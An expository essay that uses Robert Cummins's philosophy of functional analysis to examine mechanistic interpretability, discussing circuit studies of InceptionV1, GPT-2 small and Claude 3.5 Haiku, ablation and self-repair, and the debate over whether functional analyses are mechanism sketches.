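# Cummins's Functional Analysis as a Model for Mechanistic Interpretability

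## What is functional analysis, and why compare it with research on neural networks?

Functional analysis explains what a system can do by breaking that ability down into simpler abilities and showing how, when organised in the right way, they add up to the larger one. Mechanistic interpretability, the research field that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations, seems to work similarly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the field's two broad methods as taking a network apart, forming hypotheses about the functional role of each part and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses.

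The philosopher Robert Cummins gave the classic statement of functional analysis in his 1975 article *Functional Analysis*, whose argument moves from hearts to flow charts.

### What a function explains

Biologists say that the function of the heart is to circulate blood. Most philosophers who had written about such statements, including Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, assumed that the statements are meant to explain why vertebrates have hearts. Cummins thought the discussion had gone wrong by making this assumption, which nobody had properly defended.

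Hempel treated explanation as a kind of deduction, so he looked for an argument that ends with the heart's presence. Simplified a little, it runs like this:

1. This vertebrate is working properly.
2. A vertebrate works properly only if its blood circulates.
3. If this vertebrate had a heart, its blood would circulate.
4. So it has a heart.

Step 4 does not follow, since something other than a heart might keep the blood moving. Rewriting step 3 to say that blood circulates *only* if there is a heart makes the argument valid, but the new premise is false, because surgeons have put artificial pumps into living vertebrates and the blood has kept flowing. Hempel saw this dilemma. Nagel accepted the stronger premise and defended it with the example of chlorophyll, which, as far as anyone knew, green plants need for photosynthesis. He may be right about chlorophyll, but the same kind of premise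 is still false for hearts and, as Cummins added, for a left kidney when the right one is healthy.

Even if the deduction did go through, Cummins thought it would not explain anything. One can deduce the height of a building from the length of its shadow, but the shadow is not why the building is that tall. Similarly, he held that a heart is not there because of what it does, even against the obvious reply from natural selection. He did allow one kind of case in which a function explains why a thing is present. The upright piece of a sundial is there because somebody wanted it to cast a shadow and so tell the time. But if a stone had fallen from a ruined building onto a mosaic, and local people had told the time by it for centuries, telling the time would be its function but not the reason it was there. The function explains why the real sundial's upright piece is there because it gives the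 maker's reason, and hearts have no maker with reasons.

Cummins therefore reversed the direction of explanation. On his account, what a part does explains what the system containing it can do, so the heart's pumping explains why the blood circulates. The artificial pump is no longer a problem, because it explains the circulation in a patient who has one.

This leaves the puzzle of why pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is not. Hempel counted as functions the effects that keep an organism in proper working order, but this is circular, because being in working order means being able to perform one's functions. Contribution to the survival of the species is a better criterion, but it also gives the wrong answer in some cases. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive, anatomists would still explain how pigeons fly by what their wings do. Cummins concluded that we are right to speak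 of functions when we use a certain style of explanation, whatever effects it explains.

### Subsumption and analysis

Functional analysis aims to explain a capacity, which is something a system can do under suitable conditions. For example, sugar can dissolve and hearts can pump. Not everything can do these things, so something about sugar or hearts must explain why they can. Cummins distinguished two strategies for finding out what that is.

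The first, subsumption, brings the behaviour under a general law. His example is the tendency of some objects to rise in water of their own accord. Such objects are less dense than water. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes a submerged object upward with a force equal to the weight of the water the object displaces. If the object is less dense than water, this force exceeds its weight, so it rises when released. The same laws apply to bricks and corks, which behave differently only because their densities differ.

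The second strategy, analysis, introduces functions. It breaks the capacity into simpler sub-capacities (Cummins's term is "analyzing capacities") that belong to the system or its components, such that exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the original capacity. Cummins called this organisation, meaning the order in which the system exercises the sub-capacities and the connections between them, a "program". He used the word for anything that one could write down as a program or a flow chart.

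An assembly line is a simple example. We explain its ability to make a product by each worker's or machine's ability to do one task, and by the order in which they do those tasks. A worker can also do other things, such as whistle, but their function on the line is whichever ability the explanation uses. If the line makes several products, a task may be essential to one and irrelevant to another.

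Circuit diagrams in electronics work the same way. Each symbol stands for any physical object that has a certain capacity, and the lines between symbols show how those objects are organised. An engineer can see from the diagram how the whole device works without knowing what its parts are made of.

The two strategies fit together. A biologist explains what an organism can do by its circulatory, digestive and nervous systems, then explains what those systems can do by their organs, and continues until the remaining capacities are simple enough to explain by the laws of physiology. Psychologists had long used the first part of this scheme, analysing capacities into simpler ones. The behaviourist John B. Watson analysed the ability to run a maze into a chain of conditioned responses, each triggered by the previous response or by what the animal met as a result. Cummins thought this particular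 analysis had limited value, but that its strategy still dominated psychology.

Sub-capacities need not belong to separate parts of a system. Someone who knows nothing about cookery can bake a cake by following a recipe, because no single instruction calls for special skill. This explains the cook's capacity to bake by other capacities of the same cook, such as stirring and pouring, and the whole cook does both. So one can have a good analysis of a capacity without knowing which part of the system does what. Assigning each sub-capacity to the part that carries it out, which philosophers call localisation, is a further step.

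### The definition of a function

With analysis in place, Cummins could define a function. Let *s* be the containing system and *ψ* the thing *s* can do that needs explaining. Let *x* be a part of *s*, and *φ* something that *x* can do. Finally, let *A* be an analysis of how *s* is able to *ψ*. Then the function of *x* in *s* is to *φ*, relative to *A*, exactly when both of these hold:

- *x* is capable of *φ*-ing in *s*;
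- *A* appropriately and adequately explains the capacity of *s* to *ψ*, and it does so partly by appeal to the capacity of *x* to *φ* in *s*.

For the heart, *x* is the heart, *φ* is pumping, *s* is the circulatory system, and *ψ* is transporting food, oxygen and wastes around the body. The heart can pump, and the usual account of how the circulatory system transports these things relies on that ability. So pumping is the heart's function relative to that account.

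On this definition, the heart has no function until somebody specifies an analysis, and a different analysis can give it a different function without any change in the heart. Cummins argued that it sounds plainly false to say the heart functions as a noise-maker because the transport analysis is so familiar that people assume it without stating it, while nobody has a ready analysis that uses the noise. If psychologists ever explained a psychological trait by the regular thump in a person's chest, noise-making would be a function of the heart relative to their explanation, and saying so would not sound odd.

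Under this definition, the system as a whole needs only a capacity that someone wants to explain, not a function of its own. This is how the definition avoids the circularity in Hempel's "proper working order". A part's function depends on what the part now contributes to that capacity, regardless of its history. Philosophers call this a causal-role function, to distinguish it from a selected-effect function, which is the past effect that explains why a part is there today.

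The cook example needs a slightly different version, in which an activity of the whole system replaces the part *x*. The function of stirring in a given recipe may be to keep the mixture from sticking to the pot, though stirring is not itself the function of the cook. Stirring may have a different function in another recipe, or later in the same one.

### When an analysis is worth having

If any breakdown of any capacity were enough to assign functions, almost everything would have a function and the word would mean very little. Cummins addressed this worry with three measures of how interesting an analysis is. An analysis is interesting to the extent that the sub-capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain, that they differ from it in type, and that the organisation it attributes to the system is complex. The third measure is linked to the other two, because the more the sub-capacities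 differ from the capacity, the more of the explanation must come from how they are organised.

Cummins tried this out on a deliberately trivial example. Every part of a mammal's circulatory system makes a sound, and these sounds combine into a "circulatory noise". The heart gives the noise its throb, and because the heart can beat at different rates, the noise can have different tempos. These claims are presumably true, but they give little reason to say that the heart's function is to produce a throbbing sound of variable tempo. The example does badly on every measure because it explains a capacity to make noise by several capacities of the same type that are hardly any simpler, and the only organisation is that the sounds happen together. One could explain the noise by subsumption under ordinary laws about sound and lose nothing significant.

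At the other extreme, a machine whose parts can only store ones and zeros can solve logic problems and recognise patterns if it has enough organisation. This prospect is what made analysis so attractive in the study of the mind. When the organisation explains more, the physical make-up of the parts matters less, so a person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way. By contrast, a bell and a synthesizer can make similar sounds, but the explanations of how they do it have little in common.

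Cummins held that it can be more or less appropriate to talk of functions, and he drew no line between the good cases and the trivial ones. He admitted that philosophers might find this disappointing.

The three measures assess how interesting an analysis is as an explanation, not whether it is true. The circulatory-noise analysis is true but dull. A flow chart with very simple steps and very complex connections would score well even if the system it describes worked quite differently. Only investigating the system can show whether it has the proposed sub-capacities and exercises them in the proposed order.

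### From hearts to neural networks

A neural network looks like a very good candidate for functional analysis. Its parts do simple arithmetic and the whole can write an essay, so the gap between them is very wide. Researchers in the field also describe their aims in terms close to those Cummins used in 1975. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) hoped to reason about a whole network by "understanding the function of each component, and how they interact". Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the long-term agenda of the team at the AI company Anthropic in much the same way, though the team has moved over the past year towards work with nearer-term uses in safety. For Sharkey and colleagues, reverse engineering involves this same procedure, whether the object is an engine, a piece of software or a network.

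Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers design the training process, while the network learns its own internal workings. So nobody can look up what a given part is for. Cummins addressed this sort of situation in a footnote on why science cannot settle functions by asking what designers intended. He wrote that some systems, such as brains, have no known designer, and that in others, including complex computers, the real function may well differ from the intended one.

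Cummins (1983) extended the contrast between analysis and subsumption to the way psychologists explain abilities like calculating and speaking a language. According to *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument*, philosophers of psychology now generally accept that explanation in cognitive psychology is functional analysis. Neural networks do many of the same tasks as people, which is another reason to ask whether the same kind of explanation suits them.

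The word "mechanistic" in the field's name calls for some caution. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists explanations by functional role, with the heart as its example, separately from the mechanistic explanations it takes the field to seek. But Stein (2026) argues in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* that some of the field's central examples are not mechanistic explanations.

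The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights. The neuron's output, called its activation, varies with the input. Neurons form layers, each of which works on the output of earlier layers. Most language models are transformers, in which layers of neurons alternate with groups of attention heads. A head moves information from one position in the text to another, so the model can use information from earlier words when it processes a later one.

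A feature is either a property of the input that the network encodes, such as being in Korean, or the internal pattern that encodes it, often a particular combination of many neurons' activations. A circuit is a connected subset of components that together carry out a task. The components can be heads, whole layers, single neurons or features.

To find out what a component contributes, researchers interfere with it. In ablation they disable it, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and see how the network's behaviour changes. In activation patching they run the network on two inputs, perhaps two sentences that differ in one name, and copy the component's activity from one run into the other. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express the result as a subtraction. If *M* is a score for the output, such as how strongly the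 network favours the right answer, then

effect of the component = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with the component's activity replaced).

A large difference means that the component matters to the score on that input.

Researchers still disagree about which units to study. One neuron that Bricken and colleagues examined responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and findings like this led much of the field to study features instead of neurons. Some researchers have recently returned to neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest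 92.2% of neuron activations in an open language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They describe each neuron by what activates it and what later neurons do with its output, and treat similarity among the texts that activate it as secondary. This description is very nearly a causal-role function, because a neuron that activates on a strange mixture of texts may still play one identifiable role in its circuits.

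## How does a circuit study explain what a network can do?

A circuit study usually combines functional analysis with localisation, the attempt to find which part of the network has each sub-capacity. Two older studies, one of an image classifier and one of a small language model, do this in enough detail for a reader to check each step.

### How an image classifier detects curves

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. In 2020 and 2021 a group of researchers published a series of articles about its first five layers in the online journal Distill. They chose curves as a test case because the neurons that detect curves are only a few layers from the input, so researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels, and because artificial curves are easy to draw.

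In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten neurons in a layer called 3b. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from that orientation. Together the ten cover the full range of orientations.

The researchers first had to establish what the capacity was. Many of the photographs that most excited one of the neurons showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. They traced which parts of each photograph excited it, and one researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded. They then drew their own curves, and simple drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average. The curve's radius made little difference to the response, and its colour made hardly any. Angles with straight sides excited the neuron less than curves did, and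 its response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. Barely visible changes in a curve could also shift the response by several standard deviations.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explained this capacity a year later. The earliest layers contain neurons that respond to an edge at a particular angle. These feed neurons that respond to rough lines, which feed detectors for clean lines and for simple curves. Layer 3b combines the lines and simple curves into the final curve detectors. The organisation is in the weights. A curve detector has positive weights from the line detectors whose lines run along the curve. The same arrangement recurs at every orientation, so someone who understands one detector understands most of the others. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recount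 that its discoverers thought a few English sentences could describe the algorithm.

Chris Olah, one of the group, tested the explanation by rebuilding the circuit. Olah wrote a small program that set the weights of an empty network to hand-designed values, without copying them from InceptionV1. The rebuilt neurons responded to drawn curves much as the original ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but colour and texture disrupted only the rebuilt ones. The test therefore supports the account of how the network detects orientation and curvature, but the capacity to ignore colour and texture must depend on further sub-capacities that the short description leaves out. The test also shows only that this organisation is enough to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 is organised this way comes from reading its weights.

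The analysis probably missed some parts too. The group studied one neuron at a time, and neurons that responded to a mixture of unrelated things were hard to interpret this way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) examined the same layers with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the mixed activity of many neurons into features. It found that at least some of the neurons that had seemed uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features.

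On Cummins's definition, the line neurons in this analysis have the function of detecting lines. The analysis gives the curve detectors no function, because detecting curves is the capacity it explains. They would have one in an analysis of a larger capacity, such as the network's ability to recognise a cup by its round rim.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it does this.

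The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the researchers measured

logit difference = score of "Mary" − score of "John".

Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Ranking the two names correctly is a narrower capacity than finishing the sentence correctly. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which used the same task, reported that the model was about 80% accurate. So the circuit explains why the model ranks Mary above John, but not why it predicts a name at all.

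A simple procedure can do the task: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking for heads that carry out these steps. They mainly used a refined form of activation patching, in which they replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along one route, such as the direct one to the final scores. If the logit difference fell sharply, that route carried information needed for the task.

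They found 26 heads in seven classes. A head "attends" to a word when it takes information from that word's position.

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals where the first one is |
| Induction | Sends the same signal, using the record that the previous-token heads left at "went" |
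| S-inhibition | Carries the signal to the end of the sentence and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Does little normally, but raises Mary's score if the name movers are disabled |

There are three name movers, four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject of the sentence), two negative name movers and eight backups. The other nine heads belong to the first three classes. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty in training when those predictions are wrong.

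The induction heads illustrate Cummins's point that a function is relative to an analysis. Researchers already knew that these heads help to continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the heads help to predict B when A appears again. In this circuit, the same heads help to indicate where John's name first occurred.

The researchers then test their circuit in three ways. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit on its own, and *F* the average logit difference. In *C*, every head outside the circuit is replaced by its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves what such sentences have in common, including their grammar, but removes the information about which name is which.

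- **Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the model, so that |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. It was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** asks whether the two still match when both lose the same heads. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small. It was small when *K* was a random set or a whole class. But a search for the worst cases found sets that gave 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the two 87% figures are a coincidence).
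- **Minimality** asks whether the circuit needs every head. For each head the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. Each one then changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

A cruder circuit that left out the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's score, closer than the full circuit did. But it failed much more easily when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Faithfulness alone is therefore weak evidence, because an analysis can reproduce a capacity very well while leaving out parts that the model uses.

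Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model rules out whichever name occurs twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

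The study did not analyse the layers of neurons between the layers of heads. Disabling any one of these layers after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The analysis therefore leaves out some sub-capacities that the task needs.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Later work applied the same approach to much larger models, with features as the parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They trained a more readable, feature-based substitute for the model's layers of neurons, then graphed which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given input.

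For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to a feature for "ends in 5". The paths then combine to favour 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

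When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The graph contains no such procedure, so a system's description of its own method is poor evidence for a functional analysis of it.

The feature for 6 and 9 also contributes to other capacities. For example, it is active in a list of academic references, where the model predicts a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When researchers replaced it in this context with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Features for adding 4 and 5 have two effects in a problem like (4 + 5) × 3. They make the model more likely to answer 9, and they provide the 9 used to reach 27.

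The addition graph describes only one input at a time, and it leaves out how the attention heads select which positions to take information from.

### How interesting are these analyses?

None of these researchers applied Cummins's three measures to their circuits, so the ratings here are an interpretation.

| Circuit | Simpler sub-capacities? | Different in type? | Complex organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
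| Curves | Slightly, at each layer | Barely, since edges, lines and curves are all shapes | Yes, though the same pattern repeats at each orientation |
| Names | Yes | Mostly, since the heads find repeats, pass on positions and copy words | Yes, with several routes between positions in the sentence |
| Addition | Yes | Partly: recalling 6 + 9 is memory, but estimating a sum is still adding | Moderately, with two paths that meet |

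The name circuit does best by Cummins's criteria because finding a repeated word and copying another are much simpler than picking out who received the drink, and neither involves understanding what giving is.

The curve circuit explains the detection of one shape by the detection of others, much as Cummins's dull example explains the noise of the circulatory system by the noises of the heart and vessels. But in the curve circuit, the arrangement of the parts matters. Line detectors add up to a curve detector only if their lines follow the curve, whereas the heart and vessels only have to sound at the same time.

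The analysis of the curve circuit would also score higher on Cummins's measures if it went down to the multiplication and addition of pixel values. These operations are far simpler than detecting a curve and quite unlike it, and 50,000 multiplications need a great deal of organising. But a list of those multiplications would help a reader much less than the account in terms of lines, and Cummins's measures don't specify where an analysis should stop.

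### What happens when a part is missing

Cummins's example of the left kidney shows that a part can have a function without being necessary. The left kidney removes waste from the blood even when the right one is healthy, and an account of how the animal gets rid of waste will include it. Similarly, a network component may have a function even if disabling it by ablation changes almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues found a case like this when they disabled all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to raise Mary's score. They picked the eight with the strongest effect and called them backups. Four of these closely resembled the name movers, but the others varied, and one seemed to track and copy the subjects of clauses. The researchers suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of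 a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

The comparison with kidneys is imperfect because both kidneys work all the time, whereas the backup heads do little on these sentences until something else fails. On Cummins's definition, the function of these heads depends on which capacity one wants to explain. They matter little in explaining how the intact model picks Mary, but they are central to explaining how it can still pick her without its name movers.

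In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that "backup" is not a very good name for these heads. In more ordinary text, they sometimes move names even when nobody has disabled anything. They also move names in the original task if they receive the information that normally goes to the name movers. Rushing and Nanda speculated that many heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. They also noted that some heads, including induction heads, do not seem to have such substitutes.

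They also measured this kind of compensation, called self-repair, in several models on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct next word, leaving aside its influence on later components. Then

self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is the remaining 0.3, which the rest of the network made up. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next. Sometimes the network overcompensated and predicted the word better without the head.

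Only some self-repair resembles a second kidney taking over. Perhaps 30% of it, on average, comes from a step that rescales the network's activity before the final scores. Removing a head tends to shrink the total activity, so this step amplifies what remains. In the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes another 39% of self-repair to the two negative name movers. These heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have raised, so they lower it less when the name movers are gone. In neither case does another component take over the missing head's function.

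Rushing and Nanda therefore called ablation an unreliable tool. It can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, which may make the network behave erratically. They thought these problems had a limited effect on circuit research, though, because a researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide whether each component belongs to it. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and because self-repair is incomplete, it seldom hides them.

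### Showing that a part matters and showing what it does

A functional analysis has to establish both that a component belongs in a circuit and what it does there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call the first causal relevance and the second causal role, and argue that researchers often establish only relevance. In one of their examples, a zebra finch's song breaks down at once when experimenters briefly silence a certain region of its brain, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further along, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does.

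Their remedy is to state what operation a component performs and work out what should follow if that is right, including what should stay the same. Parts of the GPT-2 study already meet this standard. Wang and colleagues suspected that the duplicate-token and induction heads signal the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself, so they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position signal was different. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. With sentences that had a different name in the same position, it was under 8%. An ordinary ablation would have shown that these heads matter, but not which of the two hypotheses was right.

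The researchers tested the name movers' role in a similar way. If these heads copy whatever name they attend to, they should do so for names in general. The researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence about the duplicate-token heads is weaker because the team ran out of time to check from the weights whether these heads copy positions.

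Even a full list of the parts' roles would not show how the parts are organised, and Hu and colleagues treat this as a separate question. When a mouse is about to move, matching regions in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time. So either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which studying each side alone could not have shown.

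The completeness test does something similar for the GPT-2 circuit by removing heads in combination. The sets of heads that gave the worst scores usually came from several classes and followed no pattern that Wang and colleagues could interpret. They could say what each class of head does, but not why the circuit and the full model performed differently without those particular heads.

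## Is a functional analysis a complete explanation or a sketch of a mechanism?

Circuit researchers try to find which part of a network has each sub-capacity. Cummins thought an analysis could be good without this step, but some later philosophers have argued that an analysis that doesn't identify the parts is only a sketch of a fuller explanation.

### From functions to mechanisms

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's 1993 book *Discovering Complexity* is about decomposition and localisation, two strategies that scientists use to investigate complicated systems. Decomposition is much like Cummins's analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists the book among the case studies, mostly from biology, that made mechanisms a major topic in philosophy around the turn of the century.

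In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001), Carl Craver connected this work to Cummins. He accepted Cummins's definition of a function but thought it left too much open, because Cummins had not said what counts as a system or as organisation. He also thought Cummins's three measures picked out symptoms of an interesting analysis, not what makes it interesting. He therefore proposed that the system should be a mechanism, meaning a set of physical parts and their activities, organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end result.

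To explain what organisation is, Craver used the philosopher William Wimsatt's account of wholes that lack it. A property of a whole is merely the sum of its parts' properties if:

- it stays the same when the parts are rearranged or swapped;
- adding or removing parts changes only its amount;
- it survives taking the whole apart and putting it back together;
- the parts do not help or hinder one another in ways that affect it.

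The volume of a glass of gin passes all four tests, but the circulatory system's ability to deliver oxygen fails them because a kidney cannot replace the heart and the order of the vessels matters.

These tests handle the curve circuit better than Cummins's measures do, because they directly check whether the arrangement of the parts matters. Shuffling the line detectors' connections would stop the circuit from detecting curves, so it fails Wimsatt's first test and counts as organised. The name circuit in GPT-2 small fails the fourth test, because some of its heads work by reducing other heads' attention to the wrong name.

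Craver also required an account of how the parts are arranged in space and time. A full description of the heart's role must include which vessels it sits between and how fast it beats. This requirement makes claims about functions more precise and easier to test, but it excludes Cummins's cook, whose stirring and pouring are not activities of separate parts. Craver allowed that there might be other interesting kinds of organisation.

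### The mechanism-sketch argument

Ten years later, Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver went further and argued that functional analyses are themselves incomplete descriptions of mechanisms. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* quotes their argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Psychological explanations are functional analyses.
2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
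3. Mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations.
4. So psychological explanations are mechanistic.

Most philosophers of psychology accept the first premise, and the third follows from what "sketch" means, so the dispute is about the second. Piccinini and Craver supported it by arguing that if a sub-capacity helps to explain a larger one, specific parts of the system, or a specific arrangement of them, must have it, since otherwise it would be an arbitrary division of the larger capacity. They also held that what something does and what it is made of depend on each other, so an account of only what it does is incomplete. For example, a psychologist might explain face recognition partly by a store of remembered faces, and a neuroscientist might then find that a particular brain region stores them. In a blog post about the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini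 described this as filling in the missing aspects until the analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation.

In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis separates three claims: that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are the same kind of explanation, that functional analysis is a type of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory until someone fills in the missing details. The third is the most damaging to Cummins. He could accept that every functional analysis is true of some mechanism and still deny that it needs those details to explain.

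### Can an analysis explain without naming parts?

Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, answers an earlier version of the objection, which Craver made in a book. Craver objected that an analysis that identifies no parts either redescribes what it was meant to explain or describes only how the system might work. Weiskopf replies that we can gather evidence for such an analysis as we can for any other. Suppose we explain a child's ability to divide by the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. We can test separately whether the child has each of these abilities, and the results may show that the child divides some other way. Cummins himself required independent evidence of this kind.

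Weiskopf also objects that the word "sketch" covers two different faults. A model may be coarse, describing the right parts in little detail, or it may be wrong, including parts that do not exist or omitting parts that matter. Coarseness is often harmless. For instance, neuroscientists leave many structures inside the cell out of their models of neurotransmitter release because those structures are irrelevant to it.

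Lawrence Shapiro's reply uses a memory experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Aliya Rumana discusses in *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument*. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then a test number, and asked whether the test number had been on the list. "Yes" and "no" answers took equally long. If people had stopped searching when they found a match, "yes" answers would have been faster on average, so Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before answering. This explains why the times are equal, and it is hard to see what naming the brain regions involved would add.

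Rumana concedes this case but thinks Piccinini and Craver have a stronger argument when the aim is to explain everything about a single event, such as one person's response on one occasion. Then every factor that made a difference is relevant, including the physical parts. By this standard, the GPT-2 study is closer to Sternberg's, because it tries to explain only a contrast, namely why the model scores "Mary" above "John".

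Cummins also joined the debate in a 2017 chapter with Martin Roth. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Explanation and Integration in Mind and Brain Science*, they argued that scientists use whatever tools suit their question, and that different problems need different assumptions and ways of representing things. They concluded that asking whether one science reduces to another is a poor way to understand how science works. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that omitting structure is always a defect, though it does not refute the claim that a functional analysis omits it.

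The recipe case supports the critics. A recipe explains how someone who can stir and pour can also bake a cake. Facts about the cook's arm muscles would answer a different question, how the cook stirs. *The Distinctness Question*, though sympathetic to Piccinini and Craver, excludes cases like this from their thesis because the simpler capacities belong to the whole person. It restricts the thesis to analyses that divide a system into parts, such as the store of remembered faces, and describe each part by its function.

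However, we can watch a cook stir, while most of a network's intermediate steps are hidden. Behavioural experiments such as Sternberg's can reveal something about hidden steps. But to test a particular step directly, researchers usually have to find something inside the network to disable or replace. So localisation may be important as evidence even where the explanation doesn't need it. *Functional Analysis and the Autonomy of Psychology* draws a similar distinction between using functional analysis to explain and using it to investigate. Psychologists can use knowledge of the brain to find the right analysis without making the brain part of the explanation.

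### Studying networks as if they were organisms

Kästner and Crook applied the mechanists' approach to neural networks. They begin by criticizing explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make AI systems understandable. Its researchers usually develop many separate methods and match each to a particular situation, which Kästner and Crook call "divide-and-conquer". One popular method, LIME, fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour and shows which aspects of the input mattered most to one decision. Other methods show what would have had to be different for a person to get another decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful, but argue that no collection of their results shows how the whole system works or how it will behave in new situations.

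Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label shows that the label affected the answer, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made it easy to explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

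Kästner and Crook therefore propose studying trained networks the way biologists study organisms. Researchers should look for patterns, break capacities down, find the parts responsible and test the results by experiment, revising their hypotheses as they go. The parts may be single neurons or layers, or patterns spread across many of them. Their main case study is the curve circuit in InceptionV1.

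They do not cite Cummins. They draw on later mechanists, including Bechtel and Richardson, and Craver, whose 2001 article starts from Cummins's definition. The comparison below is therefore an interpretation.

| Step in Kästner and Crook | Counterpart in Cummins |
|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour to explain | Choose a capacity |
| Decomposition: break it into sub-functions, repeatedly if necessary | Analysis into sub-capacities |
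| Work out how the components interact | Organisation, or "program" |
| Localisation: assign each sub-function to a part | A further step, which an analysis can do without |
| Recomposition: rebuild the system from what one has learned | None |

Recomposition is a way to test an analysis, and Cummins's account barely covers such tests. Kästner and Crook regard the hand-built copy of the curve circuit as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed. This seems too strong, because a network that detected curves in some other way might also have responded to the drawings much as the copy did, and colour and texture disturbed the copy more easily than they disturbed the original.

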